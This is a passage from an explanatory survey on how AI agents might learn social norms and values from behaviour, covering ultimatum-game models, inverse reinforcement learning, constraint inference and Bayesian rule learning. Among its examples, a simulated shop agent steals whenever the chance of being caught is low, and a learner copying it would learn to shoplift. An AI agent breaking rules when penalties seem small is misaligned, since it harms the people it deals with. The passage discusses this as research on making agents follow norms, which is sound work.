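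The choice of raters also matters, though perhaps less within a group than between groups. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2014), Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton obtained similar ratings from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game. In *When in Rome* (2022), Krupka, Weber and colleagues asked people at an American university to rate tipping and punctuality, whose norms are known to differ between countries. Students born abroad gave different ratings depending on whether they had to match other students in the United States or people from their home country.

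The same person can therefore know two norms and report either one accurately. Krupka and Weber suggest writing the norm as N_g(a), where g is the group, and expect it to affect only people who see themselves as members of that group. An agent advising a foreign student on a restaurant tip would need to know which group the student has in mind, and it cannot learn that from the ratings.

Finally, raters may agree on an answer that none of them believes. Suppose everyone in a group privately thinks it is fine to keep six dollars out of ten, but expects the others to call it inappropriate. They will all mark it as inappropriate and earn the bonus. The working paper's instructions asked raters to answer truthfully, but they also defined appropriate behaviour as what most people agree is right, and raters earned the bonus only for matching.

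When people earn a bonus for matching others' answers, they may report what they think others believe instead of their own views. This may not be a flaw for predicting behaviour, since people often act on what they think others expect. Whether such agreement would make a division fair is a separate question. Researchers can detect a gap between perceived and actual views by also asking people what they themselves think, with no bonus for matching. Without that second question, an agent acting for landlords might turn away unmarried couples because each landlord wrongly believes the others would object, when in fact none would.

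## Telling values from norms by watching behaviour

Researchers have to ask people for norm ratings or private opinions. A system that learns values by watching people has only a record of what they did, and the same action can come from a private value or from compliance with a norm. A landlord who turns away an unmarried couple may disapprove of them, or may only expect other landlords to disapprove. This is an identifiability problem, because several sets of parameter values fit the data equally well and the data cannot single one out.

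### One demand, several explanations

Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, studied the problem in the ultimatum game. In their model, a proposer divides a pie of 1,000 units and demands part of it:

demand = w × value-based demand + (1 − w) × norm-based demand

The value-based demand is what the proposer would keep if only their own values mattered. It rises the more they value wealth over fairness and is never below 500. The norm-based demand is what the proposer thinks others expect. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is on the value-based demand, so norm sensitivity is 1 − w. Benjamin, Choi and Strickland's formula for giving has the same form, except that their w is the weight on conforming.

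Suppose the norm-based demand is 500 and a proposer demands 600. If v is the value-based demand, then

w × (v − 500) = 100

For every v from 600 to 1,000, some w satisfies this equation. The table shows three proposers who make the same demand when the norm is 500, and what each would demand if the norm rose.

| Proposer | v | w | Norm 500 | Norm 600 | Norm 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 600 | 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
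| Ben | 700 | 0.5 | 600 | 650 | 700 |
| Cleo | 900 | 0.25 | 600 | 675 | 750 |

Ada ignores the norm and prefers a roughly equal split. Cleo would like to keep almost everything but mostly does what others expect. Watching them a hundred times under the first norm would not help an observer tell them apart.

Seeing the same person under a second norm does help separate values from norms. When the norm rises by 100, Cleo's demand rises by 75, so the weight on the norm, 1 − w, is 0.75. She demands 600 when the norm is 500, so her value-based demand is (600 − 0.75 × 500)/0.25 = 900.

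This calculation works only if v and w stay the same and the observer knows both norms. If the observer must also infer the norms from the demands, each new setting adds one observation and one unknown, so the unknowns always outnumber the observations by two. This is a good reason to measure norms separately, as Krupka and Weber did.

Knowing the norms is not always enough to infer v. A proposer with w = 0 does exactly what the norm requires, so v has no effect on their demands and cannot be inferred from any number of them.

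### An experiment with simulated players

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested how well a program could recover the two parameters from simulated proposers. Each proposer has a fixed preference for wealth over fairness and a fixed weight, w, on following the norm. It learns the norm from responders' replies, by averaging the lowest demand refused and the highest demand accepted so far. If those are 650 and 550, the norm-based demand is 600, and it changes as new replies arrive.

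The researchers calibrated the simulated players to 5,950 human decisions from six earlier studies, in which people changed partners every round. In the first round, the simulated proposers demanded 558 on average and the humans 562. By the tenth round, the simulated proposers demanded 647 on average and the humans 584. One possible reason is that a simulated proposer whose demands have never been refused puts the norm halfway between its highest accepted demand and the whole pie, so a single accepted demand of 560 puts the norm at 780.

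The best-fitting distribution of w also had a mean of −0.6, although w is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, so the calibrated weights are hard to interpret as a measure of how much people care about norms.

The program had the formula and the replies each proposer had seen. It tried every combination of the two parameters in steps of 0.01, more than 19,000 in all, and kept those whose predicted demands were closest to the observed ones. With four rounds or fewer, an average of 69 combinations led to the same demand. With ten rounds, the search found a unique answer in 57.4 per cent of cases, and further rounds raised this only to about 60 per cent.

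After ten rounds, the program's predictions had a typical error of only 0.08 units on a pie of 1,000, even though more than 40 per cent of the estimates were still ambiguous. An observer who checks only whether a model predicts behaviour in the original setting could therefore miss the ambiguity.

The researchers tried two ways to reduce the ambiguity. In one, the program took the responder's role and chose replies that would widen the range of demands the proposer had seen accepted or refused. In the other, it asked counterfactual questions, such as what the proposer would demand next if a responder had accepted an earlier offer instead of refusing it. It asked about the round where a different reply would change the perceived norm most.

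| Method, after ten observed rounds | Unique answers, per cent | Average extra interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 57.4 | none |
| Further play | 86.7 | 8.2 |
| Counterfactual questions | 83.5 | 1.8 |

Both methods work by varying the norm. When the researchers let the program set the norm-based demand directly to any value from 0 to 1,000, it found a unique answer 97 per cent of the time.

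People would be harder to question because they would have to remember a particular round, imagine a different reply and report accurately what they would have done next. The simulated proposers did this without error, and the program already had their decision rule. An observer of real people has to assume such a rule. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues cite Mindermann and Armstrong's result that estimating an agent's reward function requires assumptions of this kind.

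A third explanation, which the formula does not separate from the other two, is that the proposer is selfish and is learning what responders will tolerate. Such a proposer would also demand more after an acceptance and less after a refusal, so a low w could describe either someone who respects the norm or a careful bargainer. Putting the same person in a dictator game would help to tell which.

### A language model that infers a group's policy

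In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) used a language model to infer a group's norms or preferences. Developers often steer AI assistants with written principles, but the only fixed principle here was to identify those norms or preferences and act on them.

The users were also simulated, each by a separate copy of GPT-4 with an instruction the assistant did not see, such as "be selfish when making offers". After each set of ultimatum games, another copy of the model read the record and wrote a new policy for the assistant in plain words. The researchers ran every condition 20 times, with five rounds of revision in each run.

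When all users had the same policy, the assistant's offers closely matched theirs after one revision. Selfish users offered nothing and altruistic users offered everything, so the two policies were easy to tell apart. The assistant learned more slowly when the users' manners did not fit their offers, for example when altruists were rude.

In groups that were 80 per cent selfish and 20 per cent altruistic, about 80 per cent of the runs produced a selfish assistant and 20 per cent an altruistic one. Each assistant had adopted the policy of a single faction, so a group that deployed one could not tell from the assistant's policy that its members disagreed.

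The assistant did worse when the researchers changed what the players were dividing. After learning a selfish policy from games about dollars, it made selfish offers of dollars. When the researchers replaced dollars with grams of medicine and left the rest of the prompt the same, its offers moved strongly towards its starting policy, which they had arbitrarily set to altruism. Very large sums of money had a similar effect.

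The researchers could call this a failure because they had written the users' instructions, which applied to all offers. In a real group, people who bargain hard over money might share medicine equally. The dollar games fit both a norm about all offers and one about money only, so they don't show how the assistant should divide medicine. A newer model might reason better than this 2023 version of GPT-4, but it would still need evidence about medicine or an assumption about how far the norm extends.

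When an assistant is unsure of the local norm, its model's defaults are a poor substitute, because defaults differ between models. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) compared ten language models with human proposers. Four models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the other four varied with the stakes. Only five offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. An assistant that relied on its defaults could treat people quite differently depending on which model its developer chose.

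*SCENE* (2026), a later test, gives models more to learn from. It places a model in a simulated group chat whose members follow a hidden norm, such as joking after someone shares bad news. The model sees how the others act and how they respond to its own mistakes. The test measures whether six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, infer the norm, notice a sanction and adapt. Fränken and colleagues' assistant had no comparable feedback to show that it had misjudged the medicine games.

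### Combining rewards from several people

Another group of methods learns several rewards and then the weights between them. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, start with demonstrations by different experts. They use inverse reinforcement learning to fit one reward function to each expert, and then keep these functions fixed. Next, the program shows a person pairs of behaviours and asks which is better. It assumes that

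P(A preferred to B) = exp(w·r(A)) / [exp(w·r(A)) + exp(w·r(B))]

Here r(A) lists the total rewards that behaviour A earns under each expert's function, and w·r(A) is their weighted sum.

Suppose A earns 3 from one expert's function and 1 from the other's, while B earns 1 and 3. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.6, so the person should prefer A with probability of about 0.69. If the weights are swapped, the probability is 0.31. Choosing A therefore raises the odds of the first pair of weights over the second by a factor of about 2.2. The program looks for questions that will rule out many possible weights whichever way the person answers.

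The researchers tested MORAL in two gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. In one, an agent had 75 steps to fight a fire and escort six lost people. The designers wrote the reward for fighting the fire, and MORAL learned the norm of helping people from 50 simulated demonstrations. After 25 questions, the agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps fighting the fire. After 1,000 questions, an agent trained with an established method that learns a single reward from preferences saved 5.62 people on average and spent 12 steps on the fire. That method had neither the demonstrations nor usable access to the fire reward, so part of MORAL's advantage came from having more information.

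In the other gridworld, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles. One simulated expert helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided stepping on vases. The researchers could steer the agent towards many different balances between the three tasks by changing the answers to its questions.

They then combined only the two experts' rewards and answered every question in favour of the behaviour that broke more vases. The agent still learned to break fewer of them. A simplified version of the rewards shows why. Let H be the number of people helped, C the number of tiles cleaned, V the number of vases broken and c the penalty for each vase. The combined reward is

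w₁(H − cV) + w₂(C − cV) = w₁H + w₂C − c(w₁ + w₂)V

The weights cannot be negative, so no set of answers can make breaking vases worthwhile.

Peschl and colleagues present this as protection against malicious feedback, provided all the experts behave safely. But the same arithmetic also protects any custom the experts share. If they all come from a town where people split every windfall equally, a user from elsewhere could not reverse that habit by answering questions. The weights can change when somebody supplies new answers, but they do not adjust to the setting on their own.

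### Shared values and personal weights

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a value means from how much each person cares about it. They assume that everyone in a society has roughly the same understanding of values such as comfort or sustainability. Each value i has its own reward function Rᵢ, and person j's reward for taking action a in state s is

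Rⱼ(s, a) = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ Rᵢ(s, a)

where wⱼᵢ is the weight that person j puts on value i.

For example, a city route uses 1.8 units of time and 2.0 units of fuel, while a motorway uses 2.1 and 1.2. For a driver who counts time twice as heavily as fuel, the weighted totals are 5.6 for the city route and 5.4 for the motorway. This driver therefore takes the motorway, although it is slower and time matters more to them.

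The researchers' program learns what each value means from comparisons of how well two behaviours serve it. Choices alone would reveal too little, because someone who always picks option a over b and c never shows how they rank b against c. Once the program has learned the values, it uses each person's behaviour to estimate how much weight they give each one.

In a simulated fire, where agents weighed professional practice against saving lives at any cost, the program recovered every weight to within about 0.002. In a simulation based on Shanghai's road network, it reproduced the drivers' routes exactly but sometimes got their weights wrong:

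| Value | True weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | 0 | 0.148 |
| Comfort | 0.33 | 0.405 |
| Efficiency | 0.67 | 0.447 |

This driver did not value sustainability, which the simulation measured by fuel use. But driving on faster roads also used less fuel, so a driver who wanted only to save time looked like one who also wanted to save fuel. The learned weights still ranked 95 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of routes correctly.

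The mistake would matter if the driver had to choose between two equally comfortable routes, one quicker and the other more economical. Under the learned weights, the driver should choose the economical route if it saves more than about three units of fuel cost for each extra unit of time cost, but the real driver would never choose it. A private value and a social norm are just as hard to tell apart when they always lead to the same action.

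The method does not represent norms explicitly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest including the effects of norms in the model of the environment, for instance as a chance that someone detects and punishes a violation. That would account for a driver who obeys the speed limit for fear of a fine. But a driver who obeys it on an empty road at night, out of respect for the rule, would still appear to prefer driving slowly.

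Each person's weights and the shared meanings of the values are fixed across contexts. The researchers recognise that this may be too simple, because fairness can mean balanced give and take in one context and an equal division of work in another. They also suggest that a driver might usually favour speed but switch to sustainability in a densely populated area. They leave modelling such changes to future work.

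*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, extends the method to groups. Its program learns a set of weights for each cluster of similar people, and behaviour to suit it. In a simulated fire with 15 agents and five sets of true weights, the program usually found four clusters. It correctly predicted about 97 per cent of the agents' preferences in comparisons not used in training. In a driving simulation with 28 agents and 14 sets of weights, it found four to six clusters and correctly predicted about 91 per cent.

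Clustering lets people in one society differ, but it still assigns each person one set of weights that applies in every situation. Someone who divides money equally among friends but bargains hard at work does not fit into any single cluster. This work also leaves context-dependent weights to future research.

### Letting context change the weights

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, do let the weights change. Their weights apply to moral theories, and they call them credences. A credence can stand for one person's confidence in a theory or for the share of a population that supports it. The method learns nothing from behaviour. It takes the starting credences and each theory's rating of each action as given, and then adjusts the credences separately for every action:

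new credence of t for action a = α × starting credence of t × g(a, t)

The number g(a, t) is between 0 and 1 and is low when the context makes theory t unreliable for action a. If several features of the context matter, their numbers are multiplied. The constant α makes the new credences add up to 1.

In their example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under blockade can save either an unconscious patient or a supply of scarce insulin. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, and 0.4 in deontology, which judges them by rules. It cannot reliably predict how long the blockade will last, so g is 0.1 for the utilitarian rating of saving the insulin and 1 for every other rating. The credence in utilitarianism therefore falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.4), or about 0.13, for saving the insulin and stays at 0.6 for saving the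 patient.

This adjustment doesn't change the robot's choice. The insulin scores 1 and the patient 0 under utilitarianism, while the insulin scores 0 and the patient 3 under deontology. Even with the original credences, the patient scores 1.2 overall and the insulin 0.6.

In a second example, the adjustment does reverse the choice, with a surprising result. The rule-based theory is now a form of utilitarianism that follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it does not. Both theories rate the insulin above the patient:

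| | Insulin | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Rating by two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted credences, in the same order | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.13 and 0.87 |
| Weighted rating | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot saves the patient, although neither theory recommends it. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to prefer one action to another whenever every theory does. Szabo and Modgil argue that the result is acceptable and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for instance, women were admitted at higher rates than men within departments but at a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into.

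The comparison is only partly reassuring. In the second example, both theories are unreliable about the insulin (g = 0.1 for each). Because the credences must add up to 1, the reductions cancel out, and the insulin is scored as if both ratings were fully reliable. The patient gains because the theory that rates that action at zero loses credence for it. If the robot used the same credences for both actions, the insulin would win by one point whatever those credences were.

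Szabo and Modgil also prove that, for any two sets of credences, some context turns the first into the second. As with the models of fairness, a modeller who picks the context's effects after seeing a choice can explain any choice, so observers could not infer the starting credences from behaviour. The paper contains proofs and worked examples but no experiment, and Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their credences this way or that agents should.

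### Taking a learned reward somewhere else

Of the methods that learn from behaviour, only Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' program separates a person's own values from the norm they are following. The others may learn a reward that mixes the two. Such a reward can work well in the community where the program learned it, partly because it includes that community's norm. In another community, the agent will still follow the old norm as if it were one of the person's own values.

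Suppose an assistant learns from Cleo in a place where the norm-based demand is 700. She demands 750, and the assistant records that amount as her taste. It then bargains for her in a place where the norm-based demand is 500. Cleo would demand 600 there, but the assistant still demands 750, which responders are more likely to refuse. If it had learned in the second place and bargained in the first, it would have demanded 600, which is 150 less than she would.

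Differences between real communities can be larger. An agent that treated the Lamelara whale hunters' average offer as a preference all humans share would give away more than twice as much as a typical Machiguenga proposer.

The norm can also change when an AI acts in a person's place. An assistant that learns from its user's choices learns from behaviour under the norm for humans, but people will judge the assistant's offers by the stricter norm that Niszczota and Antoniou found for language models.

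More data from one community will not separate values from norms if everyone there follows the same norm. Observing the same people in different settings is more useful, for example at work and among friends, or before and after they emigrate. Separate ratings of what is appropriate in each setting would let the observer estimate how much of the change in behaviour comes from the norm.

Until such data exist, an assistant could keep every explanation that fits. If it cannot tell whether its user is like Ada, Ben or Cleo, it can safely demand 600 where the norm is 500, because all three would demand 600. Where the norm is 700, their demands range from 600 to 750, so the assistant should ask the user before it makes an offer.

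## Norms as rules that limit the pursuit of reward

In the formula for Ada, Ben and Cleo, a norm raises or lowers a person's demand. A norm can also be a rule that forbids certain actions. A waiter who finds a customer's wallet does not usually weigh its contents against the discomfort of stealing. If norms work like this, a designer could keep them out of the reward function and let the agent pursue reward only through actions the rules allow.

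### Where a norm can enter an agent

*A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (Morris and Cushman, 2018) uses reinforcement learning to compare rival explanations of why people follow norms and to identify which part of a decision a norm changes. For example, the norm of tipping in a restaurant might be a term in the reward, so that a diner weighs the guilt of not tipping against the money saved. It might instead limit the diner's options, so that leaving without a tip never occurs to them. Or it might be a habit in the policy, the part of an agent that maps situations to actions, so that the diner tips because tipping has worked out well before, without considering what would happen this time.

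Habits can persist when the reasons for them no longer apply. Cushman (2015), in *From moral concern to moral constraint*, mentions American travellers who feel compelled to tip foreign waiters 20 per cent in places with no such norm. Someone who tipped only to meet local expectations would stop on learning that there were none.

Researchers have also looked for habits by making people decide in a hurry, which leaves less time for planning. In the dictator game, some studies found that hurried people gave more, others found no effect, and a few found that they gave less. Morris and Cushman suggest that participants in different studies may have perceived different norms. A better experiment would also vary whether the norm was present, to check that hurry matters only when it is. They note that researchers have often not run this experiment.

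A habit lets an artificial agent follow a norm with little computation because it requires no planning. But if the community drops the norm, the agent will keep following it until enough new experience changes the habit.

### Penalties and strict limits

If an agent gains 12 units of reward by breaking a rule and loses 10 as a penalty, it has a net gain of 2 and breaks the rule. A penalty of 15 would prevent this, but the agent would still break the rule for a gain of 16. A strict limit removes the action from the agent's options, so the size of the gain makes no difference.

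The utility functions for fairness in earlier sections all use penalties, so a large enough sum should buy any breach.

The problem is worse when the penalty depends on getting caught. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes a simulated shop where an agent can buy or steal a trinket. The trinket is worth 60 to the agent and costs 30, and a thief who is caught loses 100. Ignoring a small charge for time spent in the shop, buying is worth 30 and stealing is worth 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of being caught. The agent therefore steals if p is below 0.3. If p were only 0.05, the penalty would have to exceed 600 to deter it. A program that used IRL to learn from this agent would also learn to shoplift.

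Cushman raises a similar puzzle about people. The values we learn from reward and punishment exist to be traded off against one another. They can explain why murder always feels highly undesirable, but not why it feels strictly forbidden even when the alternative seems worse. The prohibition may feel absolute because the value is so strong, or because the rule has law-like content. The feeling might also come from the standards people use to judge others, though psychopaths make surprisingly normal moral judgements and still behave very differently from other people.

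An observer may be unable to tell whether people treat a norm as a penalty or as a strict limit. If nobody in a community has ever stood to gain more than 8 by breaking a rule, a penalty of 10 and a strict limit lead to the same behaviour. The behaviour differs only when somebody stands to gain more than 10, and an AI agent may have more to gain by breaking the rule than the people it learned from did.

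If rules are strict limits, two of them can conflict and leave the agent with no permitted action. Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* describes an earlier method that gives each rule a weight and breaks the set of rules with the smallest total weight. The method weighs rules only against each other, never against reward, so if rules with weights of 5 and 3 conflict, the agent breaks the second, however much reward it could get by breaking the first.

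Rules also have exceptions. For example, a robot forbidden to enter homes uninvited should still enter one if someone inside is calling for help in a fire. A dissertation by Neufeld describes the Normative Supervisor, a module that uses defeasible deontic logic to guide a reinforcement learning agent. Deontic logic deals with obligations and permissions, and "defeasible" means that an exception can override a rule's usual conclusion, although someone still has to supply the exceptions.

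### Norms that depend on the past

Arnold and colleagues argue that IRL cannot learn some norms. In standard IRL, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Many norms also depend on what happened earlier, such as who arrived first in a queue or what somebody promised last week.

Taking turns is a simple case. Each evening a household robot gives one slice of cake to either Ann or Ben, and the state records only that there is a slice to give away. If the reward for giving it to Ann is higher, Ann gets it every evening. If the rewards are equal, alternating earns no more than any other pattern, and a robot that tosses a coin will choose the wrong person half the time. Arnold and colleagues prove the general point with an example in which the right action in one state alternates between visits. For any reward that depends only on the state and action, at least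 one optimal policy always takes the same action in a given state, and any such policy breaks their norm on half the visits.

The robot can take turns if the state also records who had the last slice. The reward is then

R = 1 if tonight's recipient is not the last recipient, and 0 otherwise

and the best policy is to alternate. So the original reward failed because the state left out a relevant fact, and not because a reward cannot represent taking turns. Morris and Cushman note that modellers often deal with the past in this way, by adding whatever matters to the description of the present.

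Arnold and colleagues anticipate this repair and reply that the state would have to contain the agent's whole history to allow for every conceivable norm. The agent would then never be in the same state twice, so it could not apply what it had learned. If the state contained only the relevant parts of the past, something other than IRL would have to select them.

They prefer to write norms as explicit rules in temporal logic, which can describe what must happen over time. With A for "Ann gets the cake" and B for "Ben gets the cake", taking turns is

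G(A → X B) and G(B → X A)

where G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The agent then maximises reward only among the actions that satisfy the rules as far as possible. A program that checks this rule must also remember who had the last slice, but it can work out from the rule that this is what it needs to remember.

In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) tested IRL on a simulated robot that cares for a sick person. The robot should give care if the person's latest signal was consent, and withhold it if that signal withdrew consent. Each signal had a 10 per cent chance of appearing at any step, so about 80 per cent of steps had no new signal. After watching 30 correct demonstrations of 30 steps each, the IRL robot took the wrong action on 30 to 70 per cent of steps in each of 500 trials.

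This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The state also recorded whether the robot had given care at the previous step, so the robot could obey each new signal and otherwise repeat its last action. It would then make no mistakes after its first signal, and a reward of 1 for each such action would teach it to behave this way. The program could not learn this reward because it attached rewards only to states, not to actions in states. The robot's current action did not affect the next signal, so the best policy under any reward on states was either always to give care or never to give it.

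Kasenberg and colleagues' reply to the suggestion of adding memory is stronger than their experiment. They argue that a designer who knows which parts of the past matter to a norm already knows most of the norm. Their alternative, norm inference, looks for an explicit logical rule that fits the behaviour, and that rule determines what the agent has to remember. They concede that other methods might also learn what to remember, for instance by storing it in the hidden state of a neural network, but the result would be harder to inspect.

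Their own program searches for short rules that the observed behaviour breaks much less than random behaviour would. It measures a breach by how many steps one would have to delete to make the rest comply. Suppose the cake goes to Ann, Ben, Ann, Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben, Ann, Ben and Ann. Deleting one of the two consecutive Anns leaves perfect turns, so one deletion is enough. Ten coin tosses would need 4.5 deletions on average, so taking turns is a good candidate for a rule. The search is slow, and Kasenberg and colleagues expected it to take a long time to find the rule about consent. Somebody must also specify which facts, such as consent, the rules may mention.

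A rule that fits someone's behaviour may not be one they follow. When Kasenberg and colleagues applied norm inference to simulated agents pursuing random rewards on a small grid, following the inferred rules often earned nearly as much reward as the agents had earned.

### What might have been done instead

Arnold and colleagues also object that people judge an action partly by the available alternatives. In Falk and colleagues' study, for example, responders refused an 8–2 offer more often when the proposer could have offered 5–5. A state that lists the proposer's options can represent this too, so such judgments are no harder to capture in a reward function than taking turns.

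Getting an agent to explain its choices is harder than getting it to reproduce behaviour. Somebody who asks a robot why it is standing in a queue may want to know its purpose, the rule for queueing or how it learned to queue. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) may reproduce the behaviour without enabling the robot to answer any of these questions. IRL may also treat two actions as opposites when they serve the same norm, such as calling a nurse for somebody in pain and holding their hand.

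Rewards can therefore express norms about time if they are computed from the right memory. But finding out what to remember is part of learning a norm, and standard IRL leaves this to the designer. Explicit rules also have a practical advantage, because people can read a rule, object to it and change it without retraining the agent from new examples.

### Inferring a rule from the path nobody takes

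Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers limits on behavior from demonstrations. In its basic version, the observer already knows what the demonstrators want and looks for limits that would explain why they did not get it in the easiest way. For example, if people who are plainly in a hurry walk around a lawn, there may be a rule against crossing it.

Suppose there are three ways through a park. Crossing the lawn takes 4 steps, the path takes 6 and a long detour takes 10. Each step costs one unit of reward, and people choose by the softmax rule. With a set of rules C, the probability of taking an allowed route τ is

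P(τ | C) = exp(r(τ)) / Σ exp(r(τ′))

where r(τ) is the total reward for the route and the sum covers every route that C allows. A forbidden route has a probability of zero.

With no rules, each walker has about a 12 per cent chance of taking the 6-step path, so the chance that three walkers all take it is about 0.0017. Forbidding the lawn raises this to 0.95. Forbidding the detour as well raises it only slightly more, to 1, because few people would take the detour anyway. The program therefore adds only the rule about the lawn. If it kept adding rules for such small improvements, it would forbid everything it had not observed.

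The method learns most from temptations that people resist, and almost nothing about places where nobody wanted to go. It also depends on starting with the right reward. The walkers may have kept to the path because they disliked wet grass. With a penalty of 8 for crossing the lawn, the chance that all three take the path is 0.94, so their choices don't show whether they were following a rule or avoiding something unpleasant. An equal split in a dictator game is ambiguous in the same way. A program built on the assumption that dictators want only money would infer a rule against keeping more than half, even if the dictator just disliked inequality.

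Scheutz and Little use a more cautious method in a simulated supermarket. If every demonstrator takes the same action in a given state, the program treats that action as obligatory there. If demonstrators differ, it permits the actions they took and forbids all others. It also looks for steps that all the demonstrations share, such as picking up a basket and later paying.

An agent that takes only demonstrated actions can learn the task without breaking any rules, provided that the demonstrators broke none and its actions always have the expected effect. But Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action nobody demonstrated may be a poor choice rather than a forbidden one. If all the shoppers turned left because the baskets were on the left, the agent would conclude that turning right is forbidden.

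### Learning rules from a list of candidates

A learner that tracks its confidence in each rule can correct its mistakes. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built such a learner for a simulated world with apple trees, a river and private plots. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and an agent's appearance marks it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

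The learner starts with 68 candidate rules. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's land. Others are obligations with a deadline, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps when more than 30 per cent of it is dirty. The learner initially gives each rule a probability of 5 per cent. It then watches the others, works out how likely their actions would be with and without each rule, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

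new odds = old odds × P(action | rule) / P(action | no rule)

In a simplified example, an agent stands beside an apple on someone else's land. Taking the apple has a value of 1, leaving it has a value of 0, and breaking a rule lowers an action's value by 1. Without a rule against taking the apple, the softmax probability of taking it is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. With the rule, taking it has a value of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as leaving it, so each action has a probability of 0.5.

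| What the agent does | Probability with the rule | Probability without it | Learner's belief in the rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the apple | 0.50 | 0.27 | 8.9 per cent |
| Takes the apple | 0.50 | 0.73 | 3.5 per cent |

Each time an agent leaves an apple, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.86. After ten such observations, the learner's belief reaches 96 per cent, above the 95 per cent threshold for following the rule. A single violation would then lower it to 94.7 per cent, and the learner would stop following the rule.

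The speed of learning depends on how much the learner assumes others mind breaking rules. If the penalty for a violation were 3 instead of 1, five observations would be enough. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents learn the content of the norms, while the designer fixes the penalty for breaking them. Their design is a version of the approach that puts a fixed weight on complying with a norm that varies. The agents represent rules separately from their own rewards, but they follow prohibitions because of a penalty that a large enough reward could outweigh.

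The learner also assumes that all the other agents know the same rules and generally follow them. This is often false, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out, but it saves the learner from working out what each agent believes. It also lets the learner combine evidence from everyone. If three agents each leave an apple, the learner counts this as three observations about one rule instead of one observation about each agent's taste in apples.

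### How well the learner did

In the first experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn norms by trial and error, without a model of the world, had needed millions. Groups that followed the rules also collected more reward and ruined fewer apple fields than groups without rules.

But the learner also inferred many rules that did not exist. After 300 steps, it had found 83 per cent of the real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of its inferred rules were real, or roughly four out of thirteen. Watching for longer helped it find more of the real rules, but it added false ones even faster, so the share that were real fell from 47 per cent a quarter of the way through.

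Some of the false rules came from accidental regularities. For example, the learner inferred that nobody may move when more than 55 per cent of the river is dirty. Regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so it had no examples of anyone moving in those conditions. Other false rules overlapped with real ones. A duty to clean the river when it is 30 per cent dirty implies a duty to clean it at 40 per cent, but the learner updated each rule separately and did not account for this redundancy.

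The learner also made the opposite mistake. Farmers had a duty to pay cleaners in apples, but they had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner gave this rule a probability of only about 40 per cent. A human observer might have noticed that the farmers were trying. The same mistake is easy to make about fairness, since people who have too little to share may still believe they should.

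Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then gave the agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that knew no rules. A prohibition on overpicking apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations tended to disappear even with lifespans of 600 steps, because each applied to only one role and newcomers had few chances to see it followed. The agents in this experiment also chose at random which uncertain rules to follow and chose again every ten steps, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through.

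In a final experiment, three learners with no experienced agents to copy came to agree on rules by trying some out and watching one another. Many of these rules were useless, such as not moving while facing east. The agents followed them because breaking any rule they believed in, useful or not, lowered their utility. No agent punished violations in any of these experiments, so the agents had no sanctions to learn from.

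### Learning what not to do

In the *Value Learning* essay sequence, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that learning norms may be more achievable than learning everything people value. He reasons that ordinary AI research already improves systems' ability to do what people ask, and that catastrophes are more likely to come from systems that have not learned what to avoid. If AI systems can avoid the worst mistakes, people will have time to work out what they want and build better systems.

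Shah also points out that norms can be learned, since people learn them. Children learn not to litter or take other people's things, whereas adults struggle to say what their own values are. People can readily recognise violations of familiar norms, so researchers can check whether a system follows them. People already depend on unwritten norms when they delegate work, such as the norm that a cleaner must not deliberately break the vases.

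A system might learn some norms without watching anyone act. An unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have avoided knocking it over, and a clean carpet suggests that they don't walk on it in muddy shoes. According to Shah, learning norms may be easier than learning a complete account of human values, but not necessarily easier than other approaches to safety, such as building systems that accept correction.

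Norms do not give an agent anything to maximise. A rule against littering, for example, forbids one act in a park but does not rank the many others a person might choose. This is a difficulty because most AI methods need an objective, and Shah acknowledges that norm-following has no obvious one. Arnold and colleagues propose giving the agent a separate goal and using norms to limit how it pursues that goal.

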